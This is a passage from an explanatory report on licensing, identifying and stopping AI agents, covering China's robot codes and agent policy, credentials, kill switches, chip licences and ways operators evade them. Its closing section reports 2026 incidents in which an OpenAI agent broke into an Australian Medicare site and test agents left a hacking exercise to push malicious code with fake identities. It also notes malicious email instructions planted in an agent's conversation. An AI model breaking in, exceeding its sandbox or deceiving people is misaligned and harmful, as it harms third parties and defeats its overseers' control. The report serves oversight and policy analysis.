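A harder problem is that an unregistered agent can claim to be a person. Arbel and colleagues say that their scheme would not impose new identity checks on people acting for themselves. But a supplier that doesn't check people's identities has to detect agents posing as people. If it received 1,000 orders a day without agent credentials, 20 of them from agents, a detection program that caught 90% of the agents and wrongly flagged 2% of the people would stop 18 agents and about 20 people. The supplier would have to ask all 38 to prove who they were, or risk liability for the agents it let through.

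Governments could require everyone to prove their identity for every purchase, but that would sacrifice a great deal of privacy to catch a few agents. Estonia could do this more easily than the United States because its residents already log in to many services with a national electronic ID. Even there, an agent with its owner's PIN would look like the owner.

Compulsory registration would also miss break-ins and cryptocurrency deals, as brokers' and banks' checks do. The penalties would still make it harder for unregistered agents to spend their money at ordinary businesses, as money laundering rules do for criminals.

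A law could reduce the burden by requiring registration only for agents that place orders above $10,000. The threshold would have to apply to total spending over a period, because otherwise an agent could split a $30,000 order into ten orders of $3,000. If those orders went to ten suppliers, each would see only $3,000, so the bank that paid all ten would be better placed to notice that the agent had crossed the threshold.

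## China's identity codes for robots and filing rules for agents

Estonia's agent codes and the AI AGENT Act are still bills, but China already has a register for humanoid robots, with more than 28,000 machines on it. In May 2026, the month the register opened, the Chinese government also published a policy on software agents that raises the possibility of a register for them.

### A 29-character code

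A standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched the robot platform in Beijing on 22 May, together with a specification for managing humanoid robots from production to recycling. Under the specification, each robot has a permanent 29-character code. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the order of the characters.

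| Characters | Part of the code | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country | Where the robot comes from |
| 3–6 | Company | The manufacturer |
| 7–12 | Model | The design and its technical features |
| 13–29 | Serial number | The individual robot |

Like a medical device's identifier, the code lets a manufacturer find every robot of a given model and lets an investigator identify a single machine.

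The leading manufacturers already had their own numbering systems. According to *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!专家:增强我国机器人产业的国际话语权与竞争力* (陈, 2026), the committee consulted more than 50 manufacturers and let companies define some of the code's contents so that existing numbers would be compatible.

By launch, more than 100 companies had enrolled over 200 models, with an average of about 140 robots per model. Unitree, one of the best-known manufacturers, has connected all its machines. It is harder to judge how much of the whole industry the platform covers. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) cites a ministry count of more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July, about twice the number on the platform in May, but some of the ministry's models may have been prototypes that were not for sale.

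### Repairs, recalls and a phone scan

The specification also covers robots after they leave the factory. A repairer who replaces a key part must get authorisation, relink the code to the robot and retest it, as Xinhua reported in June. Stored data must be erased before a robot is recycled. Manufacturers must recall robots that share a defect, and nobody may refurbish and resell scrapped robots, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

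These records are meant to help settle who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot drops a box on a worker's foot. The warehouse operator blames the manufacturer, which says the operator overloaded the robot. The maintenance record might show that a repairer had replaced a wrist motor the week before and never retested it.

The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a much fuller record, including joint wear, battery condition, precision of movement, work environments and AI training history. Some of this may still be only a plan. Ticong (2026), in *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears*, reported that Hubei province intended to feed live operating data into the platform and use it to warn of worn parts, but would start official numbering only after national standards came out.

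A passer-by can scan the code with a phone to see the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). Under Hubei's plan, a later owner could also look up the service history. Guangming Daily doesn't explain who may see the operating data or whether the police would need permission.

None of the four parts identifies the robot's owner. The police can trace a car's owner from its number plate, but someone knocked over by a delivery robot could find out only who made it by scanning it. They would still need the manufacturer, the seller or the platform to tell them which company was running it.

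### Whether a robot needs a code

Official reports differ on whether the code is compulsory. Xinhua's June account describes a rule of "no code, no market access", and Beijing Daily reports that the specification "mandates" codes for all humanoid robots. But Guangming Daily notes that China had so far introduced only group standards and was still developing mandatory national ones.

Under China's Standardization Law, an industry body writes a group standard for its members, and other companies can choose whether to adopt it. The specification's "must" therefore binds companies that have agreed to follow it. The specification alone doesn't make it illegal to sell or use a humanoid robot without a code. Customers can still make the code necessary in practice, for example if a city government refuses to buy robots without one. More than 30 leading manufacturers and a group of cities, including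 Beijing and Wuhan, have signed agreements to promote the system.

The ministry is now trying to make the code a legal requirement. On 5 November it published draft measures that would cover every kind of robot, including factory arms and cleaning machines, and invited comments until 5 December. The financial news site CFi.CN describes how the draft would work.

A manufacturer would first request codes through an official platform. It could normally request up to three times as many codes as the number of robots it had built the previous year, and would need evidence of higher production to get more. This limit would make it harder to stockpile codes and sell them to other manufacturers.

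The manufacturer would then have to put a code on each robot before it left the factory. The code would appear in human-readable and machine-readable form and in the robot's digital storage, and nobody should be able to erase or alter it. The manufacturer would report the robot's details to the platform within 20 working days of attaching the code, so a customer could have a robot for several weeks before its record was complete. For robots already sold, manufacturers would file the original serial numbers.

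The draft relies on a new national standard with a slightly different code, which contains the manufacturer, a product description, a sequence number and other information. Companies that adopted the 29-character code in May may have to adapt it. The technology site IT Home points out that the national standard is also formally voluntary, but becomes binding in effect once a government rule requires companies to use it.

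CFi.CN's account mentions no penalty for leaving a robot uncoded. If the ministry issues the draft as a formal ministerial rule, it can impose warnings and limited fines under China's Administrative Penalty Law, but an ordinary policy document can't create penalties. The draft also places its duties on manufacturers, so it isn't clear that an owner would have to switch off a robot that arrived without a code.

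### Three levels of decisions for agents

On 8 May, two weeks before the robot platform opened, the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) issued the *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains an English translation.

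The Opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. If the bicycle shop were in China, its owner might decide for themselves whether to sign a lease, require the agent to ask before ordering from a new supplier, and let it reorder inner tubes from a familiar one. The Opinions don't set amounts or list which decisions belong in which category.

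Users must also keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions. If an action is irreversible, the final say is of little use unless the user has it before the agent acts. The shop's owner can cancel an order for inner tubes that the supplier hasn't packed yet, but can't take back an email that has revealed the shop's prices to a competitor.

Supervision would be stricter in sensitive sectors, where the internet regulator and the sector's own authority would decide which uses to allow and would apply filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The shop's purchasing agent would probably fall under this lighter supervision, while an agent that renewed prescriptions, like Doctronic's software in Utah, would probably fall under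 the stricter kind.

The proposed register is at a much earlier stage. The Opinions call on officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", where an agent could have a digital identity and declare what it can do. Others could look up its developer, deployment, technical protocols and any certificates. Agents could also use the platforms to find one another. For instance, the shop's agent could search for a delivery company's agent and check that the two could exchange orders. The register would therefore be partly a business directory, and the Opinions put it among the foundations for developing the industry, outside the chapter on security.

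### Guidance without penalties

English-language accounts give the document different labels. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines". Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) calls it a "policy framework" but also says that the agencies "laid out rules", which could suggest that the document is enforceable.

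The Chinese title, *shishi yijian*, means "implementation opinions", a common name for policy documents that tell officials how to carry out a programme. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the opinions as a concrete measure for carrying out the government's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Under Chinese law, agencies can't use such a document to create a licence or a fine. Accordingly, the passage on sensitive sectors provides for filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations" and standards. An authority would need a power in another law to recall an agent.

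The Opinions can still influence companies a great deal, because the agencies that issued them also write binding rules and supervise the firms that build agents. A company that ignores the Opinions may have to redesign its product later. Some binding rules may come soon, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its 2026 plan.

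### Filing the service instead of the agent

China's binding filing rules for AI apply to companies and the services they offer. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to file them with the internet regulator within ten working days of launching the service. It must submit the algorithm's type and purpose along with a self-assessment, and display the filing number on its website or app. A company that fails to file and refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) and ordered to suspend updates.

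The *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services* extended this system to chatbots and similar products in August 2023. Companies offering them to the public generally complete a security assessment and a filing before launch, so the process is closer to a licence than the word "filing" suggests. Under official technical requirements, companies check at least 1,000 sampled answers by hand, and at least 90% must be acceptable.

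These tests examine what a chatbot writes, so they wouldn't reveal whether a fraudulent invoice could fool an agent. Zhao observes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations focused on content, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

Like the list of providers in the AI AGENT Act, one filing could cover a service with millions of users without distinguishing one user's agent from another's. A bicycle shop that built an agent only for its own purchasing wouldn't need to file, because the 2023 measures exempt organisations that don't offer the service to the public.

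| | Robot codes | Filing of AI services | Agent registration platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has an entry | Each robot | A company's algorithm or service | Each agent, or possibly each type |
| When the duty begins | Before the robot leaves the factory | Around the public launch | Undecided |
| Who files | The manufacturer | The company offering the service | Undecided |
| Legal force in December 2026 | Voluntary, with a binding rule in draft | Binding | A policy aim |

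### The missing factory gate

A manufacturer can attach a code to a robot before it leaves the factory, and the robot will keep that code through several owners, just as an aircraft keeps its manufacturer's serial number when its registration mark changes. Someone who wants an uncoded robot has to build one or remove the code from an existing one, and can't make a thousand copies of it overnight.

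The bicycle shop's agent has no similar moment. It might begin when the owner writes its instructions, when it gets access to the payment card, or when it sends its first order. If the owner copies the setup for a second shop and changes the supplier list, a register would need a rule for whether the copy is a new agent. The closest equivalent to leaving the factory is when the agent connects to a gatekeeper such as a bank or an online marketplace.

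The specification's rule on repairs would be easier to adapt to agents. It addresses the risk that a robot with a new key part may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests. A similar rule could require a new check after a major change to an agent's model, tools or limits, although owners can make such changes far faster than technicians can repair robots.

A robot's code identifies mainly its body. The company that supplies its AI model can change how the robot behaves without touching the hardware. The law firm Han Kun explains that control over one robot may be divided among the manufacturer, the model company, the cloud platform and the customer. It advises companies to find out who can update or stop the robot remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct its decisions. If a faulty software update made 500 robots malfunction, their codes would help locate them,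 but only someone with access to the software could correct them all quickly.

### Enrolment, enforcement and surveillance

The official accounts of robot codes from May and June give the number of robots enrolled and the companies that signed up, but no case of a manufacturer punished for selling an uncoded robot. Police don't need a code to deal with a robot that is causing trouble in front of them. In March, for example, officers in Macau took away a robot that had startled passers-by, according to Guangming Daily. A code would have been more useful afterwards, for tracing where the robot came from.

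There is more evidence of enforcement against AI services. In June 2025 the internet regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. The campaign targeted services that had skipped the required filing, but also tools for faking people's faces and voices, so we can't tell from the total how often a missing filing was the reason. There are no penalties under the Opinions themselves.

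Public criticism of the robot platform as surveillance has been fairly mild. The Next Web argues that China's AI rules have consistently favoured "state visibility" into how people use the technology, and that the robot codes extend this approach. The operating record could reveal much more than the code itself, because a home robot might log which rooms it works in and when the family is out. Erasing the robot's memory before recycling protects the family from the next owner, but not from anyone with access to the platform.

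The next standards could add to this concern. Guangming Daily reports plans for standards on identity recognition and electronic geofencing, which keeps a machine out of certain areas. A robot could store a map of forbidden areas and check its own position without transmitting its location. If a central platform did the checking, enforcing the same safety rule would create a record of the robot's movements.

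A register of agents would raise a similar problem, since the Opinions also propose traceable records of what agents do in important settings. Investigators could use these records to find out why an agent emptied a bank account. But the Opinions call for agents to respect "mainstream societal values", and officials could use the same records to see what people had asked their agents to read or write. One safeguard would be to leave detailed logs with the owner or provider and require them to hand over only the relevant part after an accident.

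## Identifying and stopping software that can be copied

Unlike a humanoid robot, the bicycle shop's purchasing agent can be copied in seconds. To license such agents, a government has to decide what counts as a single agent, how others will recognise it, and where someone can stop it.

### Five ways to count the shop's agents

Suppose the owner runs two agents through one account with a model provider. One buys stock and the other answers customers' emails. The owner edits each agent's instructions once a week. Together the agents hold 30 conversations a day, and in each one the agent starts three helpers for small jobs such as comparing prices. The size of a register depends heavily on whether each account, agent, edited version, conversation or helper needs an entry.

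| What gets an entry | The shop's entries in a year | What revoking one entry stops |
|---|---|---|
| The account | 1 | Both agents |
| A lasting identity | 2 | One agent, however often the owner has edited it |
| A configuration (the model, instructions, tools and permissions) | 104 | One week's version of one agent |
| A conversation | 10,950 | One exchange with a supplier or customer |
| A process (one run of an agent or helper) | 43,800 | One small job, which has probably finished |

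A million shops like this would need two million entries for lasting identities, or almost 44 billion a year for processes. The number of processes could grow quickly if agents used more helpers. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. With 100 helpers per conversation instead of three, the shop would need about 1.1 million process entries a year, even if it bought no more stock than before.

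Computer hardware doesn't provide a natural unit either. A single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that one piece of hardware can handle requests from several instances at once.

A configuration is the most useful unit for an inspector, who can test a particular model with particular instructions and tools. But the shop's weekly edits would soon make the test results outdated. A lasting identity lets suppliers build a record of an agent's behaviour, although the owner can replace all the software behind it. A register could combine the two by licensing the lasting identity and recording each new configuration under it. The shop would then hold two licences and update each entry weekly, and its logs would record the individual conversations.

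### Copies, helpers and their parents

Copying raises the question of whether a new agent inherits the old one's record. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) suggests that a saved conversation should keep its identifier when someone reopens it. If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each should get a new identifier linked to the original. An agent that combines two earlier ones should be linked to both.

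These links matter because a copy can inherit a problem. If a supplier's email plants a malicious instruction in the purchasing agent's conversation, every later branch contains the instruction too. The company running the model can record the links automatically when customers use its copying function, but a customer who pastes the old conversation into a new one by hand leaves no link.

Sub-agents can be linked to their parent agent in the same way. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents to make them. If each sub-agent gives the telephone company an identifier that leads back to its parent, the police can trace all the calls to the user.

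The links are harder to maintain when the helpers belong to different companies. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent divides a request among specialised agents, often built by other firms, and argues that emerging liability rules still assume a single agent. The shop's agent might request a delivery from a freight company's agent, which might use a third company's agent to fill in customs forms. If the forms are wrong, an investigator will need records from all three firms.

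Permissions also have to shrink as agents pass them on. If the purchasing agent gives ten helpers its own $500 weekly limit, together they could spend $5,000. The bank therefore has to count all their spending against the original $500.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from one another by their goals. In their story about an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, investigators would use thin identity to find the person in charge, but to establish thick identity they would have to decide whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

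Arbel and colleagues propose an A-corp, which would avoid the need to count copies. The company would own the money and computing power that its AIs use, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An AI manager could give helpers narrow permissions. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a mistake could lose the company its assets. Companies that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of money. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law could also confiscate the assets of a company that did harm.

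That could work for agents that plan over months and protect their resources. It is less likely to work for the shop's agent, which may not change its behavior after a fine. Thin identity is more useful here because it leads to the owner, who can change the agent's settings.

### From an identifier to a refused order

To enforce a software licence, an authority first needs someone to confirm who the shop's owner is and link that person to the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues call this "identity binding" and stress that the link doesn't have to be public. A supplier might learn only that a verified business is responsible for the agent, while a trusted intermediary keeps the owner's name in case of a legal claim.

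The agent then needs a credential to prove that the identifier belongs to it. Many agents carry an API key, a long password that lets software use an online service. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it and that people often leave keys unprotected in ordinary files.

A safer credential uses a secret key that stays on the agent's computer. The supplier sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the secret key, and the supplier checks the signature against a public key in the register. Someone who recorded this exchange couldn't reuse the signature, because the supplier would send a different number next time.

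Chan and colleagues identify three attacks that a credential has to withstand. An attacker might alter an identifier on its way to the supplier, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach someone else's genuine identifier to a different agent. Digital signatures can prevent all three if the private keys stay secret, but the supplier still has to trust the organisation that issued the credential.

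That trust can be misplaced. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A lax licence for agents could likewise attract the operators who most need to reassure their customers.

The supplier also has to check the credential before accepting an order, and both sides need to log what the agent did and keep those logs long enough for investigators to use them. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard period for its cloud AI service is 90 days. Three months after an incident, OpenAI's logs would normally be gone and Google's would be about to be deleted.

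Finally, the authority must be able to revoke the permission. Revocation works only if suppliers learn of it, so their software has to check the register for each order or regularly download a list of revoked credentials. A credential with an expiry date stops working on that date even if suppliers aren't notified.

A credential's lifetime determines how long it remains valid after an authority decides not to renew it. If the authority decides at a random moment, an hourly credential will have an average of 30 minutes left, and a 90-day credential will have 45 days. But 10,000 agents with hourly credentials would need 240,000 renewals a day, and if the renewal service failed for more than an hour, all of them would lose their credentials.

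### Standards for agents inside a company

Much of the technology for such credentials already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists several standards that agents could use. OAuth lets someone give software limited access to an account without handing over the password. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM can create and cancel identities across several systems.

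In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues also leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Their planned project will start with agents inside businesses, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so the project won't initially help a supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar shop's agent.

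The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026 the demonstration project was still only planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites comments on a rolling basis. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI.)

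Many people still give agents their own passwords, and NIST says that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. A licence check can't do much if the supplier doesn't know it is dealing with an agent and so has no reason to ask for a licence.

NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. A bank could put a "connect an agent" button next to the login form. If the owner could choose a spending limit and an expiry date in two clicks, giving the agent a proper credential would be easier than copying a password into its instructions.

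### Five places to stop an agent

An authority can act against the agent's credential or against something the agent needs in order to run.

| Stopping point | Who acts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The register or another issuer | Deals with anyone who checks it | The program, and deals with anyone who doesn't check |
| Deployer's account | The model provider | Every agent that uses the account | The deployer's agents on other services |
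| Model version | The model provider | Every copy that the provider runs | Copies on other people's computers |
| Cloud hosting | The cloud company | Everything on the deployer's rented machines | Copies hosted elsewhere |
| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licence | Restricted work on that chip | Work on chips without the control |

Revoking a credential is the least disruptive option, but it leaves the program running. The shop's agent couldn't buy from a wholesaler that checks credentials, but it could still send emails or use websites that don't check them.

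Suspending the deployer's account stops the agent from using the model. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all offer this kind of control, which can apply to a whole organisation, one project or a single key. If the shop gave each of its two agents a separate key, the provider could stop the purchasing agent without interrupting replies to customers.

These accounts already work somewhat like licences, but their conditions are mostly commercial. At OpenAI, for example, customers qualify for higher usage tiers after paying set amounts between $5 and $1,000. A government could require providers to add safety conditions, such as proof of a spending cap, without building a new system for granting and withdrawing access.

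The provider can also halt a whole model version. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to limit many kinds of damage, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Knight Capital's engineers spent much longer than that looking for the fault while the trading program kept running.

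A cloud company can stop an agent by turning off the rented machine it runs on, even if the agent uses an open-weight model and has no account with a model provider. The company doesn't need to understand the agent to do this. But if the shop's website is on the same machine, customers will lose access to that too.

### One copy, one customer or every copy

The best way to stop the harm depends on whether all copies share a fault or one customer has configured its copies badly. Suppose 10,000 copies of a purchasing agent share a fault, and each causes an average of 0.001 harmful acts an hour, or about one every six weeks. Together they cause ten an hour. Revoking one copy's licence would reduce that total by only 0.001 an hour, whereas halting the version would prevent all ten.

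Now suppose that 20 copies belonging to one customer cause all ten harmful acts each hour, or 0.5 per copy, because the customer has told them to pay any invoice they receive. Revoking that customer's licence would stop all the harmful acts without affecting the other 9,980 copies.

| Action | Harmful acts removed per hour if all copies share a fault | Harmful acts removed per hour if one customer's settings are to blame |
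|---|---|---|
| Revoke one faulty copy's licence | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Revoke the licence for that customer's 20 copies | 0.02 | 10 |
| Halt the version | 10 | 10, but 9,980 harmless copies stop too |

Identifiers would let an authority distinguish the two cases quickly. Without them, it would see ten complaints an hour about the same product in either case. If all ten complaints in the first hour were traced to one customer that ran 0.2% of the copies, a fault spread evenly across every copy would be an extremely unlikely explanation. The authority wouldn't need to know which of the customer's 20 copies had caused each incident, so thin identity would be enough.

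An authority may have to decide whether to halt the version before it has this evidence. If 10,000 copies each do work worth $2 an hour, halting them costs $20,000 an hour. If they place ten mistaken orders an hour that cost $50 each, the damage is $500 an hour, so it would make sense to investigate while the agents keep working. If each mistaken order cost $5,000, the damage would be $50,000 an hour, and the authority should halt the version first. It should also act sooner when the harm is an injury or something else that money can't undo.

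A delay in deciding to stop an agent can matter more than a delay in carrying out the order. If an agent committed ten harmful acts an hour, a shutdown that took 35 seconds would allow about 0.1 more acts on average, while officials who took six hours to agree on the order would allow 60.

Averages can also hide a sudden failure. As with faults in driverless fleets, one situation might trigger the same mistake in many copies. If a malicious email reached all 10,000 purchasing agents at once, thousands could send payments before anyone noticed. An automatic limit on unusual payments would work better here than even a very fast halt.

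### Licences that expire inside a chip

Controls built into chips could apply to someone who runs a model without a provider or a cloud company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. This processor could block certain work, such as training a very large model, unless the chip had a current licence signed by an authority.

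The licence would expire unless the authority renewed it. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls its connection to the outside world and could block a command to stop. If the chip needed a new licence every month, blocking messages wouldn't help the owner, because the chip would stop doing the restricted work when its current licence expired.

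This would give great power to whoever issued the licences. A government could refuse to renew a critic's licence, or use renewals to pressure another country. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power by having the chip always allow some basic uses, including small-scale computing and approved models. The chip could also require signatures from several governments, so that none could grant or refuse a licence alone.

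These controls are still mainly a proposal. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but acknowledge that early ones might be less secure and enforce simpler rules. They also expect the controls to work only on the most advanced AI systems, because people will always be able to get enough ordinary computing power for small jobs. The bicycle shop could probably run a simple purchasing agent on a desktop computer that needed no licence.

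A chip licence also naturally applies to computing work rather than to an agent, because one chip may serve hundreds of agents. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) offer a theoretical design that ties the licence to one deployed agent. The licence would give the agent a limited amount of computing power for a fixed period. Before each renewal, people affected by the agent could spend a special currency to support or oppose it.

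The design gives more weight to the number of people on each side than to how much any one of them contributes. It scores each side by adding the square roots of the individual contributions and squaring the sum. If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One opponent who contributes 36 units has a score of 6² = 36. The supporters win even though they contributed only 20 units. Supporters need a larger margin to start an agent than to keep one running, and no amount of support can raise an agent's computing budget above a separately certified safety limit.

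The method could suit an agent that manages a town's traffic lights, because residents can judge the results and later reverse a bad decision. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harms, and consider the main unsolved problem to be that an agent might manipulate the people voting on it. A computing budget also limits how long an agent can work but not how much harm each action can do. The shop's agent could send $50,000 to a thief with almost no computing power.

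### Ways around a licence

When someone runs an open-weight model on private computers, the provider has no account for that user and no way to shut the model off. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, but many kinds of fraud don't need the most capable model. Ansari notes that controls outside a model can keep working even when someone retrains it to remove its safeguards.

The main reply is to check agents where they need something from other people, such as a bank payment or a phone line. These checks also affect honest people who run their own agents, so they need a simple way to get a credential. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. A similar service could issue identifiers to privately run agents, with stronger identity checks for those that move large sums.

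Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep admitting agents without identifiers, perhaps with limits on how often such an agent can use them. A wholesaler might accept five orders an hour from an unidentified buyer and 500 from an identified one. An honest hobbyist could still buy inner tubes, while someone trying to flood the wholesaler with false orders would need many separate identities.

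A banned operator might borrow or steal a credential instead. Keys that expire quickly and can't leave the owner's device make theft harder, but they don't stop an owner from lending a credential. Chan and colleagues compare such lending to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. Making lenders responsible for what borrowers do would discourage it. But an owner whose credential was stolen could be wrongly accused, so investigators need evidence beyond the identifier.

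An operator can also register again under a new name after losing a licence. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. Checking a person's or company's legal identity makes re-registering harder, and a ban on a company should also cover its owners. A refundable deposit would help. If a fraudster expects to make $1,000 before losing each licence, a $10 registration fee won't stop them, but losing a $2,000 deposit would make the fraud unprofitable. A deposit that large would also be a serious obstacle for a student with a harmless project, so the size of the deposit should depend on what the agent is allowed to do.

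An authority may have no direct power over an agent hosted abroad. It can ask the host's government for help, and domestic banks and suppliers can refuse credentials from countries with poor checks. A trusted computer in a known place could also estimate roughly where a chip with a secure identity is by timing its replies to messages. Delaying a reply could make the chip seem farther away but not nearer, since the chip can't make messages travel faster. This method would usually identify only the country, which might be enough to enforce a rule on where a dangerous model may run.

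None of these replies is reliable against a government that wants to evade the rules. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use, and judged thirteen adequate against a user with few resources. None was adequate against a state running its own AI, and seventeen were inadequate, mostly because the state would no longer depend on a company that could enforce the controls. Licences can still help a country control ordinary businesses and criminals, but they can't replace an agreement between governments.

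### What an identifier reveals

An identifier that helps the police trace a fraudulent agent can also help companies track an honest person. Suppose someone's personal agent books a clinic appointment, contacts a divorce lawyer and applies for a job. If it gives the clinic, the lawyer and the employer the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records could link all three activities to one person, even without knowing the person's name. The times and details of those activities might then reveal who the person is.

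The connected records could be useful to criminals as well as advertisers. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that attackers could learn which services an agent often uses and plant malicious instructions there. Companies might also score people by their agents' past behaviour and refuse service to someone whose agent only resembled fraudsters' agents. People who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, could lose a safe way to use agents.

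One reply is to give the agent a different identifier for each business. The clinic, the lawyer and the employer would then have no shared identifier to compare, but an intermediary could still trace each one to the same person if a court required it. The agent could also prove a single fact, such as that it has a valid licence, without revealing its owner's name or its other permissions.

This makes some fraud harder to detect. If an agent cheated three marketplaces out of $100 each, none of them could tell that the others had dealt with the same agent. The intermediary could link the three cases, but its database would be an attractive target for hackers and for governments looking for their critics. Splitting the records between two organisations would help, since someone would need both halves to identify a person.

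Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with identifiers rather than requiring them everywhere. They think identifiers are most justified when agents make large payments or contact people. The bicycle shop's agent would need an identifier to spend $10,000 but not to look up the price of inner tubes. If a supplier later disputed the order, a court could release the name behind that transaction without opening the shop's other records.

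## Real agent incidents tested against each kind of licence

Most proposals for licensing agents are designed for products that work for a customer, like the bicycle shop's purchasing agent. But three of the best-documented incidents of 2026 involved agents that no customer was using. OpenAI ran the agents in two of them, and a British government institute ran those in the third.

### The Medicare website

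Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), it also wrote files to the server, but investigators had no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information.

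The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's research team had been using the agent for internet research, while OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation". The agent was not working for a customer in either account.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after searching billions of past training and test runs. The company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

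### A British test on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July it ran a hacking exercise for agents in a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records ten runs in which agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

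Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs. It fell between a pure research model and an ordinary product. Anthropic offered it only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

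The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents while they worked.

### Two companies investigating one break-in

On 16 July the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had detected the intruder that week, removed it and informed law enforcement. The company didn't know which model had powered the attack.

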